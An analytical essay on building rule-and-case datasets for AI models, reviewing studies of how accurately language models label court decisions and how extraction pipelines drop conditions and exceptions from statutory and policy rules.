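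This format avoids some of the losses in the bookkeeper's case. The raters judge several possible actions, not just the one somebody took, and the variants can show which detail changes the judgment. However, Feng and colleagues expect ambiguous cases to make weak precedents. That is sensible when the ambiguity comes from a missing detail, since someone can add it. But on Hart's account, cases that stay contested with all their details filled in are the kind that give a vague rule its meaning.

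The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers the best argument for leaving deep reasons out. People who disagree about justice can often agree that a particular decision is right, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. If a schema required a principle for every verdict, they would have to argue about the principle. But his argument doesn't justify recording only the verdict, because Sunstein's judges also agree on a narrow explanation, such as "she was told in confidence and the supplier could have checked". He also concedes that cases alone are not enough, because any two cases are alike in endless ways and a reader needs some idea of which similarities count.

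Caputo therefore wants both general rules and decided cases. In Hart's positivist account, law comes from recognized authorities and not from morality. The general rule comes first, and decided cases gradually fill in its meaning. In Caputo's proposal, people choose principles, a model generates applications of them, and the people mark the applications that match what they meant. When people with different principles approve the same result, developers can use it without settling their disagreement. He offers this as a starting point and reports no experiment. Still, combining rules and cases seems right for a schema. It needs the rule's wording, linked cases with their material facts, and the narrow ground of each decision, but the deeper principle can be optional.

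### When a simpler schema is better

Leaving out detail can be defended, because a schema is supposed to simplify. A record that kept every nuance of a court's opinion would have to reproduce the opinion, and each extra field gives annotators something else to disagree about.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* that rich fields can be hard to fill in. Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the judge followed the text of a law or its purpose. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of the labels on average, with a kappa of 0.47. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether the law should treat everyone identically or correct for disadvantage. Each annotator needed more than an hour per case, so the team labelled only 110 of 489 cases. In *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible*, Chih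 (2025) trained an older model on a simpler task, recognizing holdings, discussion of evidence and application of law in Taiwanese criminal judgments. The model was correct about 70% of the time.

But labels can be informative even when annotators fill them in inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues asked ten models to predict how a justice would answer the central question in a case, without naming the justice. Every case had a majority and a dissenting opinion with opposite answers, so a model that knew nothing about the justice would be right exactly half the time. The team then gave each model a profile of the justice, built by answering the 14 questions for the justice's earlier opinions and averaging the answers. Average accuracy rose to 62%, and accuracy on dissents rose from 9% to 41%. Averaging helps because random mistakes partly cancel out over many opinions, which can't happen in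 a single training record.

Suppose 30 of 100 rulings depend on a limit. A schema that records only the verdict omits the limit and gets those 30 wrong. If annotators fill in an extra field for the limit incorrectly 20% of the time, by missing real limits or inventing false ones, adding the field reduces the errors to 20. If only 5 of the 100 rulings depend on a limit, the same field raises the errors from 5 to 20. As a rough test for individual records, the field helps when its error rate is below the share of records that need it, assuming that a missed limit and an invented one are equally harmful.

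By this test, the reply succeeds for speed limits, filing deadlines and benefits decided from an application form, where few cases depend on anything the form leaves out. It is much weaker for fiduciary duty, where the outcome often depends on someone's role and reasons. It also fails if "simple" means one verdict for the whole case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a legal domain with 26 relevant factors, which allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different case descriptions. Almost any new case will differ from a precedent in some factor, so the precedent's overall verdict rarely settles the new case. Dividing the same domain into a tree of issues, each depending on at most five things, leaves no more than 32 combinations per issue, and fewer than 150 precedents would resolve the whole tree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) also organizes by issue the legal reasoning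 it extracts from judgments. Such a schema has more fields than a single verdict, but each field covers a narrower question, so annotators have a better chance of labeling it consistently.

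## How accurately models label court decisions

Splitting a judgment into narrow questions helps only if a model can answer them, and published accuracy varies widely. Models almost always get the date of an offence right, but a 2026 model gave the wrong reason for a police check in more than four out of five cases. Accuracy falls unevenly as labels require more legal judgment, from who won, through the facts, to the issues, the reasoning and the holding. A vague definition can make a simple fact harder to label than a court's decision.

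### Who won

Custody disputes are mostly about where a child will live. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract this outcome from French appeal court decisions. For each child, the model recorded the arrangement just before the appeal, which the trial court had usually set, and the one the appeal court chose. Zambrano, a law professor, labelled 500 rulings by hand and tested four prompts against them. For the appeal court's decision, the model's agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, was between 0.85 and 0.89, and third-year law students scored 0.89. For the trial court's decision, the model scored between 0.69 and 0.86, and the students scored 0.64.

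The label is the same both times, but it is in a different place. An appeal court announces its own decision, while a reader has to pick the trial court's out of a history that may include several earlier rulings, some of which a court has since reversed or modified. The prompt that Zambrano used for the full dataset of 18,937 rulings was the shortest of the four, and it scored lowest on both decisions. For the trial courts, it found only 51 of 82 joint custody arrangements. (The comparison with the students is rough, because their published counts cover about 350 rulings and the model's nearly 500.)

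Zambrano's own labels served as the standard, on the grounds that legal outcomes are objective. That reasoning is fair for decisions about where a child lives, but the standard includes any mistakes Zambrano made.

In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of labels. They turned two hand-coded databases, covering the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, into 260 classification tasks. They also removed many examples of the most common answer, so that a program that always gave that answer scored only 40% overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 78%, the best result for a general-purpose model. A small Llama model that the team trained further on the databases' labels scored 87%.

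Part of that nine-point gap probably comes from coding conventions. The databases class decisions as liberal or conservative, for example, and a model that trains on thousands of such labels can learn habits of the coders that a short prompt doesn't cover. The result is still useful to anyone building a dataset, because on seven of ten tasks that the team examined closely, a small model needed only a few hundred labelled examples to match or beat Claude.

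For some appeals-court labels, the database also includes how often human coders agreed with each other. The table compares this agreement with the specialized model's accuracy, adjusted to restore the removed examples.

| Label | Agreement between coders | Specialized model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General issue in the case | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Treatment of the decision under appeal, such as affirmed or reversed | 95.2% | 91.1% |
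| Where the case originated | 83.2% | 80.1% |
| Ideological direction, first code | 94.0% | 80.5% |
| Ideological direction, second code | 85.6% | 67.5% |
| Which circuit decided the case | 100% | 93.2% |

The model comes within about four points of the coders on whether the court upheld the decision under appeal, which is close to asking who won. It falls 13 to 18 points short on ideological direction. These results fit the expected order, but the result for naming the circuit, in the last row, does not. The model got the circuit wrong 7% of the time, even though naming it takes no legal judgment and the coders never disagreed about it.

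Claude also had trouble with earlier decisions. When it had to classify the direction of a lower court's decision from the Supreme Court's opinion, it did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

A model can also score well overall but label verdicts poorly. *Democratizing Legal Analytics* (Dornelles, 2026) trained models to extract 47 fields from Brazilian drug judgments and tested them on 39 cases. Further training raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 71% to 93%, but lowered its F1 on the verdict from 0.68 to 0.26. Microsoft's Phi-4 also reached 93% overall and had an F1 of 0.96 on the verdict, but its kappa was only 0.55. Many of the fields are yes-or-no questions, and for some the answer is "no" in more than 90% of cases.

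### Facts and factors

Facts that a judgment states plainly should be easier to label than outcomes. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* with a much newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, on its minimal reasoning setting. They gave it 200 short descriptions of driving under the influence from Slovak criminal judgments. Pairs of law students labelled the same passages, and another person settled their disagreements without seeing the model's answers.

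Under the first set of instructions, 52% of the model's values matched the settled labels. The researchers then revised the definitions, categories and extraction rules, and the students labelled the passages under the new version. The model's accuracy rose to 70%.

| Fact | Students' kappa, before and after | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Type of vehicle | 0.39 → 0.60 | 90.9% → 94.5% |
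| Substance used | 0.38 → 0.64 | 39.9% → 92.3% |
| Type of road | 0.23 → 0.63 | 38.5% → 76.2% |
| Refused testing | 0.04 → 0.29 | 50.7% → 66.7% |
| Status of driving licence | −0.03 → 0.57 | 28.2% → 65.5% |
| Method of measurement | 0.30 → 0.52 | 55.7% → 63.9% |
| Reason for the police check | 0.01 → 0.47 | 21.7% → 15.6% |

The students may have improved partly through practice, but the model had no practice between the two versions. Its accuracy in identifying which substance was used more than doubled because the researchers explained more clearly what they wanted.

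The remaining errors mostly come from facts that the passage leaves unstated. If a judgment never mentions the driver's licence, the annotator needs a rule about whether to assume it was valid. For the reason for the police check, the problem was instead that the labels overlapped. When someone was driving erratically, the officers may have stopped the car for a traffic violation or because they suspected intoxication, and the instructions didn't specify which label to use. Two runs of the model on this field agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.67, but agreement with the settled labels was only 0.12, so running the model again would not have exposed the problem.

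The second offence Knap and colleagues studied was driving despite a ban, for which they asked fixed questions with set answer formats. The model's kappa against the settled labels was above 0.9 on seven of eleven questions, including the date of the offence and the length of the ban, but it was 0.08 on whether the driver had committed any other traffic violation. The students scored 0.10 on that question, mostly because one of them noted a violation that the other had missed.

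These passages were also easier to label than a full opinion because an earlier step had already isolated the conduct for which the court found the defendant guilty. The model therefore had no chance to mistake an accusation for a finding, as Nay's model did with M&T Bank.

The same risk applies to factors, which are facts that count for or against a party. Zambrano had Llama extract about 30 of them per child, including whether each parent was fit, had neglected the child or had a history of abuse, but checked only the outcomes. The model recorded abuse by the father in 1,229 rulings, and nobody measured how many of these were findings by a court and how many were allegations by the other parent. The 0.85 for outcomes is little help in judging this, because a court's order states who gets custody but often doesn't settle whether the father is abusive.

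Knap and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study in which Schepers and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with student annotators on human-rights decisions. GPT-4o matched human performance on basic labels, but it had difficulty finding all the citations, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated a prompt.

### Issues

To list the issues in a judgment, an annotator has to decide which questions the court resolved and where one ends and the next begins. *From Judgments to Issues* tests this on Italian tax courts. The researchers used a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, mainly because it was cheap: it processed 328,605 judgments for about $1,150. One of them concerned a snail farmer who wanted a refund of value-added tax (VAT) on a tractor. Shortened, its record looks like this:

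| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether a new farm that is not yet productive can deduct the VAT on a tractor |
| Outcome | It can; in favour of the taxpayer |
| Facts | The farm started in 2020; the farmer bought the tractor in 2022; the tax agency refused the refund |
| Legal references | Italian legislation and rulings of the Italian Supreme Court and the EU Court of Justice |
| Reasons for citing them | The right to deduct depends on the purpose of the purchase, not on whether sales have begun |
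| Judge's reasoning | The tractor serves the planned farming, so the lack of immediate sales does not matter |

Each record also has a short summary. The question must begin with "Whether" and make sense on its own, and the outcome must be classed as favouring the taxpayer, favouring the tax authority or "other". A judgment with several issues gets several records.

Two experts with PhDs in tax law checked 50 judgments. They first agreed to define an issue as a legal question that the judge explicitly decides, that requires interpreting or applying a legal source, and that comes with enough argument to fill the fields. Both experts then labelled 20 of the judgments independently and divided the other 30 between them. For each judgment, they listed the issues themselves before looking at the model's list.

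The model's main error was leaving issues out. In the 20 judgments that both experts read, one expert found 47 issues, the other found 37, and the model found 30. Both experts accepted 28 of the model's 30, so its precision was 93%. Those 28 were 60% of the first expert's issues and 76% of the second's. Over all 50 judgments, the model found about 1.5 issues per judgment, while the experts averaged roughly 2 in the ones they read.

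But the researchers had asked the model for the main issues, "typically one or two". The original Italian prompt for shorter judgments was stricter, asking for one or at most two. They acknowledge that this trades recall for precision, so the 60% and 76% partly reflect the instruction. A model told to list every issue would probably have found more, but it might also have invented more. Such a limit should lower recall most in complicated judgments, and the results fit that. On the 35 judgments each expert read, the model recovered 70% of the first expert's issues and 82% of the second's. If every judgment counts equally, however many issues it contains, those figures rise to 86% and 92%, because most records were nearly complete and a few long judgments were missing many issues.

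The two experts largely agreed, with an F1 of 88%. The first found all 37 of the second's issues and ten more. They apparently differed over how finely to divide a judgment or what was substantial enough to count, rather than over what the judge decided. The model's F1 was 73% against the first expert and 84% against the second. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 judgments, and the 95% interval for recall against the first expert runs from 42% to 85%.

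The researchers also ran the model twice on all 50 judgments with identical settings. The two runs agreed with an F1 of 78%, which was lower than the agreement between the experts, and found the same set of issues in only 30 judgments. Some issues are therefore missed by chance and might be found in another run. This is less worrying than the error about police checks, where the model gave similar answers each time and they were mostly wrong.

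### Reasoning and holdings

On a scale from 1 to 5, the Italian experts gave the model's statements of the outcome an average of 4.89 and its accounts of the judge's reasoning an average of 4.78. These scores measure satisfaction rather than error rates, and the experts had the model's text in front of them while rating. They rated only the issues the model had found.

The results were worse when experts checked one part of the reasoning more strictly. The model had to explain why the judge cited each source discussed in depth, and the experts marked about 81% of these explanations as faithful to the judgment. A reader could be satisfied with a record as a whole even if one in five of its explanations misreported how the judge had used a source.

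The gap between the model and the experts was widest on which sources the judge had relied on to resolve an issue. Two experts working separately produced nearly identical lists, with an F1 of 97%, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the gap. The model scored about 74% against each expert, even after a filter had removed references that did not appear in the judgment. Most of its wrong citations were to sources that the judgment mentions but the judge did not use to decide that issue.

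Labeling the parts of an opinion is a coarser way to record its reasoning. In *Dissecting Judicial Reasoning in U.S. Copyright Damage Awards*, Lo and Lu (2025) used GPT-4o to divide opinions into sections such as background facts, procedural history and analysis of damages. A copyright expert checked ten cases and found 92% of the labels accurate. Chih's older model was less accurate on Taiwanese judgments, but it had the finer task of identifying the holdings. Finding the section that contains the court's analysis also doesn't establish what the court held.

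A training set needs holdings more than any other field, but none of these studies scores them directly. *From Judgments to Issues* does cite a 2025 study by Arvin that evaluates models of different sizes on identifying holdings. In the Italian data, the closest thing to a holding is the "Whether" question together with its outcome. The experts rated how well each question avoided being too narrow or too general, and the average score was 4.6 out of 5. But they chose the same score for only 64% of the issues, their lowest agreement on any of the ratings. This is another instance of Goodhart's problem, that experts can agree on who won an issue and still differ over how general a rule to take from it.

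At least in the Italian study, models label outcomes more accurately than the use of sources. Comparisons across studies are less reliable because the studies use different models, countries and measures. In the Slovak study, accuracy on facts alone ranges from 16% to 95%, a wider spread than any difference between the levels. The type of label seems to predict accuracy less well than whether the answer is explicit in the text and whether the instructions cover cases where it isn't.

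### When people find the same texts hard

All of these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are taken to be correct. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that this is often a mistake. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published political science papers, on subjects such as taxes, gun control and negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models labelled the texts, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The three authors, who are PhD students, also labelled them, using the same written instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

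The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works with more than two coders. In the seven tasks where people agreed more, the human coders' alpha averaged 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Recent models therefore agreed with the coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other.

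Models also had more trouble with texts that people disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched one coder's label 89% of the time on average when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they disagreed. After the researchers wrote clearer instructions for one task, agreement among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so a model that disagrees with a human label is not necessarily wrong.

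This is a good reason to distrust a single coder's labels, but it doesn't show that the model's labels are right. People and models can find a text hard because it supports two answers, or because its one answer is easy to miss. The French trial-court decisions are of the second kind. The trial court had made a particular order about each child, but the students and the model with its shortest prompt both often got it wrong. The students' kappa was 0.64 and the model's was 0.69. With the longest prompt, the model reached 0.86.

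Suppose 100 rulings let a lawsuit go ahead, and in 20 of them the judge's warning that nothing has been proved comes only after pages of accusations. Two hurried readers and a model each independently miss the warning in half of those 20. Any two of them, whether two people or a person and a model, will then agree on about 90 of the 100 rulings, and all their disagreements will fall within the same 20. Nakamura and colleagues found this pattern. But the correct label for all 20 is "not decided", so each annotator gets about 10 of them wrong. Any given pair makes the same mistake in about five, and comparing their labels cannot reveal those errors.

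Clearer instructions don't fully separate the two explanations either, since they can remove an ambiguity or show people where to look. They can also increase agreement among people without improving the model's accuracy. In the Slovak study, the students' agreement on the reason for the police check rose from almost zero to 0.47, while the model's accuracy fell.

### Whether this carries over to law

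None of the 14 political science tasks involved court opinions. The three coders had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues say their results do not show how models compare with trained experts. The choice of people matters a great deal, since 165 online workers agreed with the coders much less than the recent models did.

The legal studies suggest that models label court decisions about as accurately as students do. In the Slovak data, the model agreed with the settled labels at least as closely as the students agreed with each other on 15 of 18 facts. That comparison favours the model somewhat, because settled labels contain fewer mistakes than a single student's labels. In France, the model roughly matched the students on appeal decisions and beat them on trial-court decisions. In human-rights cases, GPT-4o matched human annotators on basic labels.

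Models have done worse when compared with specialists and trained coders. The Italian experts agreed with each other more than the model agreed with either of them. The gap was a few points on issues in the closer comparison and more than 20 on citations. The specialized American model came close to the coders on simple labels but fell well short of them on ideological direction. A developer might therefore lose little accuracy by replacing students with a model, but would lose more by replacing tax lawyers, especially on the parts of a record that explain the court's reasoning.

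However, the models in the expert comparisons are old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek version both date from early 2025, and the Brazilian study, though published in April 2026, used models from 2024. The Slovak study used a 2026 model, but only on short factual passages and with minimal reasoning. Current models may well have closed some of the gap with experts, but cost partly determines whether a pipeline would use them. The Italian team also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model from 2025, and considered its output better. Because it cost about twenty times as much, they used DeepSeek for all 328,605 judgments.

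## How conditions and exceptions are lost from extracted rules

Statutes and codes state their rules explicitly, so an annotator model doesn't have to reconstruct them as it does a court's holding, but it can easily lose their conditions and exceptions. Suppose paragraph 4 of a company's privacy code reads, "Staff must delete a customer's file within 30 days of a written request, unless a complaint about the account is open, except where the customer is under 18." Under paragraph 9, staff must also keep any file a court has ordered the company to preserve.

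The sentence contains a duty, an exception, and an exception to that exception. If an adult with an open complaint asks for deletion, staff may keep the file. If the customer is 15, staff must delete the file despite the complaint. A court order removes the duty to delete in both cases. The full rule is that staff must delete the file if there is a written request, there is no court order, and either there is no open complaint or the customer is under 18. A pipeline can drop any of these parts and still produce a clear, grammatical rule.

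### One clause through the pipeline

The table shows one way to lose a qualifier at each step.

| Step | What disappears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the document | The court order, which is in another paragraph | Staff must delete files that a court told them to keep |
| Filtering passages | A paragraph defining when a complaint is "open" | Nobody can tell when the exception applies |
| Filling in the record | "Except where the customer is under 18" | Staff may keep a child's file while a complaint is open |
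| Repairing the record | "Written" | Staff must delete a file after a phone call |
| Merging duplicates | The exception for complaints, after a merger with a similar rule about mailing lists | Staff must delete files they need to answer a complaint |

Policy→Tests, the pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI*, includes all five steps. Its developers tried splitting documents into single sentences, which produced the fewest duplicates but left rules incomplete when their qualifiers were in neighbouring sentences. Overlapping groups of sentences made the model repeat itself. They settled on whole paragraphs with their section headings. This would keep the clause about under-18s but lose the court order in paragraph 9.

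One remedy is to let the model look up other paragraphs, as Erste Bank's loan checker does. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* reports that, in five runs, the model found 28 links between rules and the bank's formal policy exceptions beyond those the paragraphs stated directly. Many were valid, and some came from one paragraph referring to another that contained the exception. A model that saw each paragraph alone could not have found those.

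An optional filter in Policy→Tests selects sentences with words that signal a duty or an exception, and gives less weight to definitions. Policy→Tests warns that the filter can miss duties that lack such words or run over several bullet points. The filter could miss exceptions in a list for the same reason. For example, under the heading "This duty does not apply to", the bullet "files under a court order" contains no signal word.

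Next, the annotator model fills in the record. Erste Bank's schema makes the condition and exception fields optional, which is sensible because many rules have neither. But the software then accepts a record with no exception even when the source has one. The bank's extraction was very stable, with 33 of 37 distinct rules appearing in all five runs, but this only shows how consistently the model found the same rules. A model could still drop the same exception every time.

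In Policy→Tests, another model then reviews each record for a missing hazard (the harm the rule guards against), an empty scope, unverifiable evidence, and conflicts between a requirement and its exceptions. When it finds a problem, a repair model makes the smallest edit that fixes it. The review doesn't check for missing exceptions, and dropping an exception even helps a record pass because it removes a possible conflict. An optional logic check wouldn't catch the omission either, because it looks for rules that require and forbid the same thing.

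Merging happens in two passes. The first combines records whose fields match, including their conditions and exceptions, so it is fairly safe. The second converts each rule into numbers that represent its meaning and merges rules whose numbers are close. Two rules that differ only in a short exception usually have very close numbers, so this pass can merge them and lose the exception.

The developers' own example of a successful merger shows the danger. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect bias, but only if they meet several conditions. Under point (a), other data must be inadequate for the purpose. Under point (f), the provider's records must explain why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The pipeline merged the two as a single obligation. Yet a provider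 could satisfy point (a) and break point (f) by keeping no records. Both points are also conditions on a permission, so a provider that uses no sensitive data owes neither. The extracted rules, as the paper quotes them, simply tell providers what they must do. (The condition may be in another field that the paper does not print.)

Across the whole collection, merging reduced the 522 extracted rules to 427. The paper does not report how many mergers joined rules with different qualifiers.

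### What Policy→Tests measured

To test the pipeline, two people independently wrote rules for each sampled passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Coverage is the share of these passages for which the pipeline produced at least one rule. To measure field similarity, another model compared most of the extracted fields with the human versions and scored each from 0 to 1.

| Document | Reference passages | Coverage | Average field similarity |
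|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 55% | 0.24 |
| US government's voluntary AI risk framework | 33 | 71% | 0.26 |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | 71 | 75% | 0.30 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule, on US health records | 43 | 76% | 0.26 |

The EU figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way because the sample is small. Coverage measures only whether a rule came from the right passage, so a pipeline that turned the deletion clause into "staff must delete customers' files" would get full credit.

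The similarity scores for separate fields are more useful. The paper reports them for two small OpenAI models, with and without the later steps.

| Version | Coverage | Requirements | Conditions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| With review and repair | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| With merging as well | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
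| With review and repair | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| With merging as well | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The pipeline scores far higher on exceptions than on any other field, probably because most of the exception fields were empty. Exceptions are among the hardest parts of a rule to extract, so such a high score would otherwise be surprising. In every row, the exceptions score is just below coverage, and each coverage figure corresponds to a whole number of the 71 passages in the Microsoft standard. With review and repair, GPT-4o-mini covered 57 passages and scored 0.7887 on exceptions. To four decimal places, that is 56 divided by 71, the score it would get if 56 of the covered passages were perfect matches and everything else scored zero.

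The high score for exceptions may come mostly from pairs of blank fields, which would match perfectly if the scoring counts blanks as agreement. Written descriptions of an exception would rarely match perfectly, especially when the requirements from the same run averaged only 0.27. This explanation is an inference, since the paper does not report how many fields were blank or how it scored them, but it fits the numbers well. If it is right, a pipeline that never extracted an exception would score almost as high.

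Blanks could also inflate the score for conditions. Suppose 20% of the passages had no condition and GPT-5-mini correctly left the field blank each time. Its score of 0.43 would then include 0.20 from blanks, and the average for the other passages would be (0.43 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.29. Even then, the model might not have lost most of the conditions, because it could have worded them differently or put them in the requirement field. *Executable Governance for AI* lists "softened or dropped qualifiers" and blurred distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall" among the pipeline's recurrent failures, but gives no counts.

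The later steps did not recover the conditions. After repair, the score for that field fell by about 0.01 for both models, a negligible drop. The paper describes repair as improving coverage for both models, but coverage rose by one passage for GPT-5-mini and fell by about six for GPT-4o-mini. After merging, it fell by four passages for GPT-5-mini and rose by one for GPT-4o-mini.

The paper reports 51, 117, 77 and 140 reference rules for the four documents, exactly the numbers of rules the pipeline kept after merging. Annotators working independently would be very unlikely to produce the same totals. The paper may list one count in place of the other, or the annotators may have started from the pipeline's output. If they started from that output, an exception that the model missed could easily be missing from the reference too, and the two blanks would count as agreement.

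#### The HIPAA agent test

The developers also used three HIPAA rules to restrict an AI assistant's answers. One restricted health information to permitted uses, another banned using genetic information for insurance underwriting, and the last required the assistant to disclose payments for marketing. They sent 60 prompts to the assistant with and without these rules. A third of the prompts were harmless, a third disguised a forbidden request, and a third combined several requests.

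The rules reduced violations from 34% to 5% overall, and from 58% to 8% on the disguised prompts. This is good evidence that extracted rules can stop some bad answers, though an assistant that refused every request would have had a violation rate of zero. The test could not detect lost exceptions, because the model that judged the answers used the extracted rules as its standard. For example, HIPAA's ban on using genetic information does not apply to insurers that sell long-term care policies. If the extracted rule had omitted that exclusion, the assistant would have refused a lawful request and the judging model would have marked the refusal as compliant.

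### Rules that keep the duty and lose the exception

A more direct test is to show an expert the source passage and the extracted rule together. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, did this while measuring whether AI models obey published rules. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations and the documents that set out how OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to behave (OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution). An expert judged 53 of 56 sampled rules faithful to their passages (94.6%, 95% interval 85% to 98%). Two of the three unfaithful rules changed the force of the obligation.

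The expert noted that several of the "faithful" rules were missing a qualifying clause. One prohibition had lost an exemption for cases where complying would enable a more severe harm. Another rule, on how an AI agent should handle instructions from other agents, had lost the clause stating that the agent doesn't have to follow those instructions and should use context to decide. Without that clause, an agent could mistake the rule for a duty to obey.

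The expert was asked whether each rule faithfully stated the obligation in the passage, so it made sense to approve rules that stated the obligation but left out its qualifiers. So at most 94.6% of the rules also kept their qualifiers. Rhodes and Singer do not count how many of the 53 approved rules were incomplete. If five were, the stricter figure would be 48 out of 56, or 86%, and if ten were, it would be 77%. Rhodes and Singer found the same kind of loss in the extraction logs and in an earlier round of annotation, so it was not confined to one sample.

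One study turned extracted rules into test prompts, so a model that correctly relied on an exemption missing from the extracted rule would be marked as violating it. GPT-4o was marked as breaking 70.7% of the hard constraints tested from its own developer's Model Spec at least once. Some of those violations may have been legitimate uses of an exemption, but nobody has counted how many. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model answered the same prompts, though a model that was better at noticing exemptions would still be penalized more.

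#### Which rules the filter kept

Many of the 1,003 obligations apply to firms or committees rather than to an AI system. Three models from different companies therefore voted on whether an AI assistant could comply with or violate each rule in a single response or tool call. A majority accepted 489. The expert then checked 30 accepted rules and 30 rejected ones without knowing which were which.

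| Type of document | Share accepted | Accepted rules the expert agreed with | Rejected rules the expert would have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers' specifications | 68.0% | 17 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Financial conduct regulation | 25.4% | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 16.0% | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| AI-transparency statutes and an acceptable-use policy | 32.3% (statutes only) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

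Most of these samples are very small. The reported precision of 50% on analytical guidance is based on four rules, with an interval of 15% to 85%. The error rates on developers' specifications are better established. Of every 100 rules extracted from those documents, the filter would accept 68, about 64 of them correctly, and reject 32, about 18 of them wrongly. It would therefore lose about 18 of the 82 rules that apply to an assistant, or 22%.

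Rhodes and Singer trace this to how the specifications are written. Much of their text describes how the assistant behaves without phrasing it as a rule, and the filter tends to reject such descriptions. Statutes, by contrast, use clearly mandatory wording but often place the duty on someone other than the assistant. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, which makes the provider responsible even when the AI itself makes the disclosure. Rhodes and Singer predicted the filter would accept 60–90% of the rules from that article, but it accepted 39.3%.

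The filter could also remove exceptions that the annotator model had extracted correctly. Suppose the model splits the deletion clause into two records, "staff must delete the file on request" and "staff may keep the file while a complaint is open". Nobody can violate the second, because it only gives permission. A filter that checks whether someone could comply with or violate a rule might reasonably drop it, leaving the duty without its exception. Rhodes and Singer don't test for this. Their expert sorted 15 accepted rules by type and found ten obligations, four descriptions, one fragment and no exemptions.

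#### Severity from a single verb

The pipeline also gives each rule a severity based on the main verb in the source passage. "Must", "shall" and "may not" make a rule hard, with a weight of 5. "Should", "is encouraged to" and ambiguous wording make it soft, with a weight of 1.5. Anyone can check this method, and the weight depends on the document author's wording instead of a model's estimate of how much the rule matters. Because the pipeline uses the source passage and not the extracted rule, the severity can be right even when the annotator model has changed "should" to "must".

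Verbs are only a rough guide to a rule's importance. IBM's duty to protect confidential information uses none of the listed verbs, so it would probably be classed as soft. Developers' specifications use "should" almost everywhere, including for things the developers care about a great deal. Rhodes and Singer's ranking of models stayed the same whether hard rules counted the same as soft ones or up to seven times as much, but the weights would matter more if someone used them as rewards. The deletion clause contains "must", so a version without its exceptions would still get the full weight of 5.

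### When the rule is complete but the model misapplies it

A scenario can get the wrong label even if the record is perfect. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models the complete text of a rule and the facts of a case, so the models didn't have to extract anything. One of their rules is an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
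- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless.

An applicant aged 59 with 1,000 hours and no licence meets this requirement because of the last line. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected that applicant in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. The models that failed seemed to treat the exemption for experienced pilots as dependent on age. Simpson and colleagues call the general problem exception chain collapse. It seems to occur only with deep nesting, because the same models made no mistakes on two real British citizenship requirements that had several alternative routes but no chain of nested exceptions.

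In March 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers ran each of the seven missed cases ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. When they told it to evaluate each exemption separately, it missed only four valid exemptions but wrongly approved 20 applicants, and its total fell to 44. Telling an annotator model to watch for exceptions could also make it accept invalid ones, so this is worth checking.

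By April, most of the failures had disappeared, although no change to the model had been announced. Opus 4.6 answered 67 of 68 cases correctly with the same model name, prompt and test software. It had previously given 70 wrong answers in a row, so luck does not plausibly explain the improvement. GPT-5.4 improved from 56 of 58 to a perfect score on a set of construction insurance cases, although its two earlier mistakes could have been chance. Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly on the spacecraft cases, from 62 to 60. An error rate measured in one month may therefore not apply to the labels the same model produces the next month.

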